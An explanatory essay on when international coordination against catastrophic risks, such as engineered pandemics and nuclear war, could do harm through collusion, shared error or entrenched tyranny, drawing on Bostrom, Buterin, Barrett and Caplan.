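# When international coordination on catastrophic risk becomes harmful: the limits of coordination and the risk of entrenchment

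## What does it mean for coordination to be harmful?

International coordination on catastrophic risk means that states adjust their actions to one another's to make a worldwide disaster less likely. It ranges from informal norms, such as warning neighbours about an outbreak, to binding rules that a common authority enforces. A catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, for instance from a pandemic or nuclear war. The worst are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

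Coordination is harmful, in the sense that matters for this debate, when it leaves people worse off than they would have been with less of it, after counting the disasters it prevents. By this standard, a travel rule that costs airlines billions but stops a pandemic is not harmful, while a world authority that stops the same pandemic and then becomes a permanent tyranny might be. States are more often criticized for coordinating too little. They run arms races that none of them wants, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) suggested in *What is a Singleton?* that such races may have no solution as long as many independent powers share the top level of world politics. But the power and uniformity that could end an arms race could also keep a bad ruler in office or a bad rule in force everywhere.

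### Five ways to have more of it

An arrangement between states can grow in at least five ways. It can cover more subjects, bind more states, have stronger enforcement, last longer, or shift more decisions from national governments to a single central body. Two hypothetical arrangements show why it matters to specify which kind of growth is meant.

| Respect | A shared disease-reporting standard | A world police force |
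|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Outbreaks of listed diseases | Whatever conduct its mandate reaches |
| States bound | All | All |
| Enforcement | Reproach from other governments | Arrest and armed force |
| Duration | No end date, but any state can stop reporting | No end date, and no easy way out |
| Centralisation | Each government gathers and publishes its own figures | One command decides |

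The reporting standard and the police force both bind every state and have no end date, so by those two measures they are equally coordinated. But the police force could do far more to a country that fell out with the rest. Two people can seem to disagree about whether the world needs "more coordination" when one is thinking of the reporting standard and the other of the police force.

These respects can also vary independently. Suppose that states created a force with power only to seize stolen nuclear material, under a mandate that lapsed after five years. It would have strong enforcement and central command, but would cover only a narrow subject for a short time. The reporting standard could also become much more strictly enforced without being amended, for example if lenders began to refuse credit to countries with poor reporting records.

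The last country to adopt a shared rule can matter more to the people whom the rule treats badly than all the countries that adopted it earlier. When nine countries out of ten share a rule, a dissident or a research group that it treats badly can still move to the tenth. When the tenth joins, they lose exit (the ability of a person to leave a jurisdiction, or of a state to leave an agreement), even if their governments formally keep the right to withdraw.

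### Arrangements that stop being reversible

Much of the worry about coordination concerns how long a mistake would last. Entrenchment happens when a rule, institution or group becomes much harder to change or remove than it was to establish. A treaty that a simple majority can adopt but only a unanimous vote can amend is entrenched by design. Path dependence is broader, and means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices that could have gone differently. The side of the road a country drives on is path-dependent, but it hardly matters which side early drivers picked.

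Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that some feature of the world is very unlikely to change for a very long time. The term is neutral, since a permanent end to slavery would also be a lock-in, and few people would want that to be reversible. But each generation has its own ideas about what should last forever, and later generations have usually rejected some of them.

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify a form of government, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.

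Bostrom's most surprising example of a possible singleton is a moral code with no government behind it. Followers of the code favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can detect and punish those who break it, holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads to everyone. Bostrom counts it as a singleton if it is also prescriptive enough to steer world society towards common goals. Such a code would bind everyone and be strongly enforced without having a centre, so anyone who looks for the danger only in a world government would overlook it.

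A singleton is different from a lock-in. Bostrom's definition includes some entrenchment, because a singleton must be able to fend off rivals, but voters in a world republic could replace the government every four years while the republic stayed beyond challenge. Separately from the definition, Bostrom conjectured that a singleton might become perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent any internal challenger from emerging. He also judged it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. The trend is weak evidence for that prediction, because it has only a handful of steps and many empires broke up along the way.

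### Some against the rest

One way coordination can leave the world worse off, even though people enter it to gain, is by letting some parties bargain at the expense of others. If two states' dealings affect nobody else, they will make only bargains from which both expect to gain, because either can refuse. A greater ability to make and keep bargains can then only help them, provided that they judge their own interests correctly. This is no longer guaranteed when there is a third state, because two of the states can make a bargain that harms the other.

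In *Coordination, Good and Bad*, Vitalik Buterin (2020) argues that although everyone coordinating with everyone is better than everyone acting alone, individual steps towards full coordination can make things worse. Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator), and he came to the question through the problem of stopping a few large participants from taking over such a system. His examples of harmful steps include sellers who agree to raise their prices together, voters who sell their votes, and the citizens of wartime Germany and Japan who sacrificed themselves for their countries. In each case, a group cooperates well but harms people outside it. Buterin calls this collusion, a term he uses for undesired coordination in general.

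The simplest model is a majority game. Three players, A, B and C, share a prize worth 1, and any two of them can seize the whole prize and divide it as they like. Buterin traced one possible course of play:

| Round | A | B | C | Who has just combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nobody |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A and B |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | A and C |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | B and C |

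Both members of each new coalition do better than they did in the previous round. A and B each gain a sixth of the total by cutting C out. C, left with nothing, then offers A two thirds to change sides. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C two thirds.

No division can stop the cycle. A and B have a reason to break away unless their shares add up to at least 1, which is what they could seize together. The same holds for B and C, and for A and C. Adding the three conditions counts each player's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 3. The total must then be at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. Game theorists say that this game has an empty core, the core being the set of divisions that no coalition can profitably leave. Buterin took the result as a simplified model of why politics may have no final settlement.

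The majority game is incomplete evidence of harm, though, because the prize stays at 1, so coalitions redistribute wealth without destroying any. A different set of invented payoffs includes such losses. Three states each get a payoff of 2 when they act separately. Any two can ally and plunder the third, in a war that wastes part of what they take. All three can instead keep a pact that saves each of them the cost of defence.

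| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A and B ally against C | 4 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| All three keep the pact | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Going from no coordination to an alliance of two lowers the total from 6 to 4, and going from there to a pact of three raises it to 9, so more coordination first makes things worse and then better. The pact is also fragile, because A and B each prefer the alliance. C could persuade them to stay by giving each slightly more than 1, which would leave C with a little under 1, far better than the −4 it gets when they ally without it. But any two of the three can make the same threat to leave. Every pair can secure 8 for itself, so a division that no pair could improve on by leaving would have to total at least 12, and the pact yields 9.

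In models like these, coalitions form and dissolve without difficulty, which real ones do not. In Buterin's sequence, player A started the plotting and ended with nothing, so a player who foresaw that might keep the equal split. Buterin also listed barriers to collusion: partners may think it wrong, negotiations over how to divide the gains may stall, and someone may blow the whistle. He observed that five companies can join in something benign much more easily than in something most people condemn. A group's ability to coordinate therefore depends on the purpose, and institutions can try to make it harder to coordinate for bad purposes without making it harder for good ones. The secret ballot makes vote-buying harder because voters cannot prove how they voted.

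Telling the two apart from outside is harder. In Buterin's example, independent sellers might charge between $5 and $10 and colluding sellers between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 could come from either group. Similarly, if two governments adopted identical export controls on laboratory equipment, an outsider might not be able to tell whether they were guarding against a pandemic or protecting their own manufacturers from a competitor.

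### Everyone in agreement, and everyone mistaken

Coordination can do harm even when nobody conspires and nobody is left outside, because the participants can all be mistaken. Buterin calls total coordination ideal, though probably out of reach, but it is ideal only if the people coordinating are right about what they are doing. Suppose the three states expect 3 each from their pact, but the pact rests on a scientific error and delivers only 1 each. The total is then 3, less than the 6 they had separately and even less than the 4 left by the war of two against one.

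Separate states also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at the same time, and the differences between them help to correct errors. Bostrom gave the example of a single state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Competitors may overtake it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technologies developed elsewhere spread to it, and seeing more flourishing societies can inspire reform or revolution. None of this can happen in a bad singleton, where, as Bostrom put it, "All the eggs are in one basket." He added that a good singleton might reduce the hazard by keeping a variety of societies inside itself. But a central authority might not go on tolerating experiments that embarrassed it.

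The two harms call for different remedies, and these can conflict. Bringing the excluded party into the agreement removes a victim of collusion, but it may also remove the last independent case with which to compare the common policy. Secret ballots and rewards for whistleblowers help against collusion but do little about an honest error that everyone shares. Forking, one of Buterin's remedies, would help with both. Dissenters copy a system, remove the part they object to and run their version separately. Members of the Steem blockchain did this after a hostile takeover attempt, starting a new chain, Hive, in which the attackers had no power. But software is easy to copy, whereas people in a badly governed world would have nowhere else to set up their own version.

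Some cases combine both harms, because "everyone" in an international agreement usually means every government. If all governments agreed to return one another's dissidents, the agreement would include every government and still harm a great many people. People not yet born are not party to any agreement either, so how long an agreement lasts matters morally, as well as how many governments sign it.

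### The older argument over world government

Fear of a single world power is older than this vocabulary. Rousseau, commenting in 1756 on a plan for a European federation, thought that only a revolution could bring one about, and that it might do more harm in the moment than it would prevent for ages. Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), objected to what would come afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he held that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed the germs of goodness and then lapsed into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free republics that held no state-like power over its members, although a world republic remained his ultimate ideal. Kant expected the despotism to collapse, but the economist Bryan Caplan has more recently raised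 the darker possibility that a totalitarian world state might never fall.

The atomic bomb made world government a popular cause. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for one that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have sole control of offensive weapons. His proposal covered a narrow subject but required extreme enforcement and centralisation. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, that some invention may make ruin likely unless governance becomes far stronger, revives part of Einstein's reasoning. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a universal federation with power over armaments. Soviet leaders saw American capitalism behind all such Western plans, and the Cold War made the plans infeasible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on William Scheuerman's work, the theologian Reinhold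 Niebuhr thought that without enough social cohesion across the world, a world government could rule only by authoritarian means. In her essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers in *Men in Dark Times* (1968), Hannah Arendt argued that a central power holding all the means of violence, with no other sovereign to check it, would be a tyranny and the end of political life. Her objection, unlike Niebuhr's, would apply just as strongly if the peoples of the world grew closer together.

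## How much coordination do catastrophic risks require?

If ordinary treaties could control every catastrophic risk, there would be little reason to build the kind of central power that Niebuhr and Arendt feared. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that treaties might not be enough. But some risks require far more coordination than others, and one capable country could deal with some of the worst on its own.

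### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

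His main example of this luck is the atomic bomb, which needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard and expensive to make. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a metal object and a piece of glass had been enough, any capable student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

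Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A 15 per cent death toll is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined.

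The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

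### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups, as with the bomb made from glass and a battery. An attack that does more damage can be harder to carry out and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, one successful group anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

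A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors gain a strong incentive to use destructive power. Nuclear strategists widely believe that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers could hit back after a surprise attack, partly because their missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have survived, so each side's fear of the other could have started a war that neither wanted.

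In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many weak actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is a hypothetical planet so sensitive to carbon dioxide that burning fossil fuels raises temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that causes a disaster by accident. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Years earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they happened to be right. Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the key actors would have gone ahead even when adequately coordinated. Better coordination alone therefore can't prevent such disasters, since a united world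 could make the same miscalculation.

### Why Bostrom arrives at policing and global governance

Bostrom reaches his conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping invention is hardly realistic, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Giving up dangerous lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, makes more sense but protects only against dangers that someone has foreseen. Secrecy fails when other scientists make the same discovery, restricting materials fails when they are already widely available, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind getting caught.

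Changing people's motives would also help less than one might expect. If a campaign halved the apocalyptic residual, it would prevent devastation from a given Type-1 technology only if the remaining half were too few to cause it. Nobody knows how many people that would take. It could be one, or hundreds acting in different cities. Halving the group reduces its size by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten, halving the group would change the outcome in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which is the reduction that Bostrom considers plausible.

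The two remaining measures are preventive policing good enough to stop nearly every individual attack and global governance strong enough to stop states from defecting on the gravest matters. Policing addresses Type-1 dangers but does nothing to keep two nuclear powers from attacking each other. Global governance could forbid such an attack and inspect for weapons. A pathogen that let one person kill billions would require both measures, because a single state that declined to monitor its own citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom concludes that only the two together would protect against most black balls, including ones nobody has thought of.

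Bostrom asks for a narrow capacity, which readers often overlook. The police would have to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The global institution would have to settle only problems that would devastate civilization if left unsolved, such as great-power war, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the very worst cases of environmental damage. His argument also doesn't depend on who holds the power, so people who accept it could favor either a federation or an empire. At least in theory, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

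He also does not say whether such capacities would be desirable overall. He names serious dangers, including the capture of a world government by a pernicious ideology, but does not weigh them. He claims only that the hypothesis adds a reason in favour of such capacities, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance should find the reason about a tenth as strong as someone who gave it 10 per cent.

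Bostrom argues that states need the capacity to coordinate before a black ball comes into view, because he doubts they could build it in time afterwards. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated at any time, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need years to negotiate a treaty and set up the bodies that carry it out, and one reluctant state can hold up all the others. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a laboratory's latest result. Bostrom suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused, although he accepts that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

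The Cold War is good evidence that agreement comes slowly, but weaker evidence that the world must build strong powers beforehand, since the world got through it without them, whether by luck or not. The argument from timing also concerns dangers that give no warning, so the absence of any visible danger can never count against it. How far to act on it must therefore depend on the downsides of preparing. Bostrom's practical advice is modest and begins with steps such as background checks in some biological laboratories, tighter rules on who can buy from biotechnology suppliers, and better tracking of key materials.

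### Some risks need one state and others need every state

Protection from a worldwide disaster is usually a global public good, a benefit that every country enjoys whether or not it helped to provide it. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classified these goods by whose efforts determine whether the world gets them. The last column below shows what states must therefore do to provide each type.

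| Type of good | What supply depends on | Example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable and willing state |
| Weakest link | The weakest effort | Eradicating a disease | Every state, including those too weak to manage alone |
| Aggregate effort | All efforts added together | Limiting climate change | Most large contributors, and a remedy for free riding |
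| Mutual restraint | States not doing something | Nuclear non-proliferation | A promise from each state that could do it, and a reason to keep it |

Barrett has a further category for common standards, where what matters is that countries do the same thing.

Deflecting an asteroid requires the least coordination, even though the asteroid could kill everyone. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, an article in the magazine Resources, Barrett imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid due to hit Earth in 25 years. He argues that a single country would have enough reason to pay for the whole mission, so success would depend only on whether it was technically possible. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, was less sure that states would provide such goods without coordination, because each capable state would prefer that another pay.

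Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, where everyone's safety depended on the least careful participant. The disease was killing more than a million people a year when the campaign began. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, smallpox might still exist. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted that the world could repeat the achievement without a working state there. The campaign needed every country, but it did not need a world authority with power to compel them. The weakest countries mostly needed help, and every country had a reason to do its part as long as the others did. Poor countries would be rid of a deadly disease, and rich ones could stop using a vaccine that was costly and sometimes dangerous.

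Barrett considers climate change harder than either, because no single project can solve it and each country gains by leaving the emissions cuts to others. He compared the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions limits only for wealthier countries, with the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Once enough countries had joined, Montreal imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out or broke the rules, which made staying out expensive. Anomaly found this explanation plausible but incomplete. Industry had cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, while clean energy cost much more than fossil fuels at the time, so Kyoto required a far larger sacrifice.

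Bostrom's vulnerabilities fit roughly into this scheme. Preventing a safe first strike takes mutual restraint, perhaps among only a handful of nuclear powers. Preventing a worse form of global warming takes aggregate effort, and a few small countries could stay out without much effect. A pathogen that anyone could make is a weakest-link problem, but a harder one than smallpox, because some states might refuse on principle to monitor their citizens. Only this last kind of danger would require both that every state participate and that unwilling states can be compelled. The case for very strong global governance therefore depends heavily on how likely such a danger is.

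### When any one actor can decide for everyone

The ability of one state to stop an asteroid is good news, but one state could also affect the whole planet in harmful ways. AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016) lists geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, among Barrett's single best efforts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use the same technology to illustrate the danger of acting alone in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine twenty advanced nations that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits exceed the costs and releases enough particles to cool the Earth.

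They call the general problem the unilateralist's curse. Several actors each have the power to do something that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the act is a good idea. If the act is in fact harmful, only one of them has to misjudge it. Suppose that each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of making this mistake. The chance that none of them makes it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is

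1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If ten laboratories each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly releasing something dangerous, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

| Number of actors | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

In this model, nobody is selfish or reckless and their errors are not biased towards or against action, but the most optimistic actor decides for everybody. Real cases are messier, but the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia comes close. Many people in the nineteenth century could have released them there. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who thought that a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

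The figures in the table hold only if the errors are independent. If ten laboratories rely on the same faulty safety study, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of a release could be close to 5 per cent instead of 40. Actors can also learn from watching one another's decisions. The formula is therefore most accurate for groups whose members judge separately and in secret.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They could pool their evidence first. If they can't communicate, each can ask what the evidence would suggest if everyone else had decided against acting, and demand a larger apparent benefit before going ahead. In one version of the model, an actor should go ahead only if the benefit they see is at least 0.54 standard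 deviations above zero when two actors can each act alone, or 1 standard deviation when four can.

Voting can reduce the risk much further. If the ten laboratories released the substance only when at least six of them approved, and their errors were still independent, the chance of a wrongful release would fall from 40 per cent to about three in a million. A well-meaning group might need only a shared norm of respecting the vote. Such a norm would not restrain a member of the apocalyptic residual, so the curse supports much lighter coordination than Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability does.

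Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem. If ten states must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails about 40 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues consider this the same curse in reverse, and think some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be examples, although many reflect national interests.

The principle's main drawback is that it also holds back lone actors who are right. When most people misjudge a good idea, a majority vote will block it, and a stricter standard for acting alone will delay it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein 2020) makes this objection and cites the original paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support the principle. The objection is serious if the principle applies to everything, from scientific publication to political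 dissent, but less so for irreversible acts, such as releasing a self-spreading organism, because a good idea that the group wrongly rejects can usually be tried later.

### Could better defences take the place of control?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable. Many people in technology were claiming that individuals and small groups could do ever more damage with weapons, germs or computers, but Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse and had plotted an index of how lethal weapons were through history. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support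 teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

These observations count against the claim that vulnerability has been rising steadily, but much less against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one black ball and could be true even after centuries without a trend. Hanson's other objection bears more directly on policy. He feared that unlikely but extreme scenarios would make bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. He argued that anyone who looks for unnoticed benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for unnoticed costs. Extreme scenarios exist on both sides, so listing only the disasters that governance could prevent will always make stronger governance look better.

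In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković questioned the urn metaphor. He argued that new technology develops from existing technology in traceable steps, so researchers could map where the dangerous inventions probably lie and avoid them. He also suggested that totalitarian rule helps to create the apocalyptic residual, so heavy surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. His main illustration is a character in a Liu Cixin novel who turns against humanity after persecution in the Cultural Revolution. This fictional example is not evidence of how often such a reaction occurs.

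Another reply to Bostrom is that defensive technology can provide much of the protection he expects from police and governments. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would limit the damage from an engineered disease without anyone having to monitor every laboratory. During the Cold War, missile submarines removed much of the incentive to strike first without requiring either side to trust the other's promises. Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals made it much cheaper for countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol.

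Some people argue that faster progress in general is safer. Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in year 10 and the defence against it in year 16. If progress doubles in speed, they arrive in years 5 and 8, and the period without a defence shrinks from six years to three. But the danger also arrives five years earlier, which gives institutions less time to prepare. If the danger is a pathogen that a single group could use to kill billions, three years without a defence may be as deadly as six.

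Bostrom favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Developing a defence takes little coordination, since one well-funded country can do the research and publish it. Holding back a dangerous technology requires restraint from everyone able to develop it. States that distrust one another can therefore begin with defences.

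Defences also have limits. Bostrom warns that for some technologies, destruction might keep its advantage over protection however far science advances. A defence also has to reach the people who need it. A smallpox vaccine had existed since the 1790s, but the disease was still killing on a vast scale in the 1960s, until a worldwide campaign took the vaccine to everyone at risk. The vaccine made coordination far more effective, but countries still had to coordinate.

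### Would a united world be safer?

Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, that global governance would substantially reduce the risk of human extinction. They define a "world system of governance" as any set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes through an authority its members accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. Both a dense union of sovereign states and a world state with a monopoly on force would qualify.

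They expect such a system to make great-power war less likely, and with it the large-scale use of nuclear or biological weapons. They also expect it to reduce the rivalry that leads states to develop dangerous technology carelessly, as when a Soviet biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Countries would find it easier to act together in emergencies, rather than hoarding tests and protective equipment as they did in the COVID-19 pandemic. Asteroid defence might also benefit. Jebari and Adler cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's view that a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction in a world without institutions that foster trust, because whoever can push an asteroid away from Earth might also push one towards it.

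The philosopher David Thorstad had earlier judged that a single world government would help only modestly. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a government responsible for everyone would have only about twenty times as much incentive to prevent extinction as the US government has. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes mainly from ending rivalry between states. This is a good answer, but a world state could still have a civil war, and its factions could use the same weapons.

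Their argument also assumes a different main danger from Bostrom's. They think terrorist attacks and small conflicts are unlikely to threaten human survival, and treat war and rivalry between great powers as the central problem. If they are right, a loose union like the European Union might provide most of the needed safety without closely monitoring individuals. But such a union might do little to reduce the worst danger if Bostrom's pathogen is possible. How much coordination the world needs therefore depends partly on whether the most dangerous actors are a few governments or millions of private people.

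Jebari and Adler do not estimate how much global governance would reduce risk, and they consider how it would lower risk without subtracting any risk it might add. They expect a world system to emerge within a few centuries, if one emerges at all, which may be too late for this century's technologies. Their wider aim is to show that humanity could have a very long future. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six, and at that rate the chance over a thousand years would be 84 per cent. Only a lasting fall in risk would change this outlook much, so they need the system to be stable for a very long time, which would also make a bad system very hard to remove.

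## Could a global authority become a lasting tyranny?

Every totalitarian regime so far has had freer countries as neighbours or rivals. The economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a totalitarian world state might never fall, thinks those countries largely explain why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended when they did. He sketched the argument in a 2005 Econlib post and set it out fully in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

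Caplan uses "totalitarianism" to mean something narrower than dictatorship. While most dictators only want obedience, totalitarian rulers try to remake human nature. Because people resist this, the rulers rely on mass terror, a single party, and control of both information and the economy. Caplan attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths to such governments.

### Why the worst regimes ended

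Ordinary dictatorships have often lasted a long time, but the main totalitarian regimes did not. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and China began to turn towards markets and a more normal life soon after Mao died in 1976. Caplan argues that all three regimes could have lasted much longer. If he is right, their history doesn't show that a totalitarian world state would be temporary.

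He first argues that hardship did not bring these regimes down. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and it took foreign armies to remove him.

In the two communist cases, change came from the top, when a new leader took over. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. Deng Xiaoping allowed Chinese farming to become private in practice. Mikhail Gorbachev, whom the Soviet leadership chose in 1985, began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991. Caplan thinks the leadership could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for the post.

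On his account, new leaders softened largely because senior party officials saw more of the outside world than other citizens did, and people there were plainly richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from learning this by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But a closed country can't borrow ideas, and it may eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk to themselves. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma, in which a regime must risk either the next generation's faith in the system or the strength of the state.

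A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and no rival could overtake it while it stagnated. Stagnation might even help it survive, because avoiding all change is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could also last, because life would be equally miserable in all of them.

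The argument is incomplete without a reason why a world government would turn totalitarian. Caplan expects that a world government, if one ever forms, would begin as a democracy, but he sees at least a modest chance that it would later decay into totalitarianism. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that if the democratic government decayed, no free country would be left outside it.

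The historical evidence is thin, as Caplan partly admits. He treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as little more than one data point, because the regimes fell together. North Korea also fits his theory badly. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011, while bordering one of the richest democracies in Asia. Totalitarian regimes can apparently manage succession even with a freer neighbour, so a divided world may protect people less than Caplan supposed. But this gives no reason to expect a totalitarian world state to be short-lived.

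A world state would also have no foreign enemies, which help tyrants keep people loyal. The hostile states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* prop one another up in this way, but a world government would have to find its enemies at home. Its officials could still compare the present with the past, unless the government falsified history everywhere. These doubts about whether a global tyranny would last concern only collapse from within, because no foreign army could overthrow a world state as the Allies overthrew the Nazi government.

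Caplan worries less about surveillance than many writers on tyranny, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technologies that would keep doubters out of the leadership, such as brain scans or genetic selection for conformity, or that would keep one leader alive for centuries. More recent writers add advanced AI to the list, because an AI ruler might never need a successor.

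### What the probabilities rest on

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He also estimated the chance under four conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide freely how to use it | 3% |
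| The same technology arrives, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Much of the gap between the last two rows follows from the definition, since one government can hardly rule the world while there are still as many independent countries as there are now. The gap is therefore a weaker argument for keeping many countries than it appears. The 25 per cent is more informative, because it is Caplan's estimate of the chance that a politically united world would suffer a very long tyranny. Combined with his overall estimate of 5 per cent, it implies that he gave the world at most a one-in-five chance of uniting, since a quarter of any larger chance would exceed 5 per cent.

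None of these figures comes from a data set. Caplan acknowledged that he was guessing but defended the use of numbers. He argued that they let people show how much they fear one risk compared with another, and that people who give numbers have to revise their views consistently when new evidence arrives. In an August 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the thought that campaigns against global warming and asteroids might end in totalitarianism, and that readers who feared for their own future were taking his chapter too seriously.

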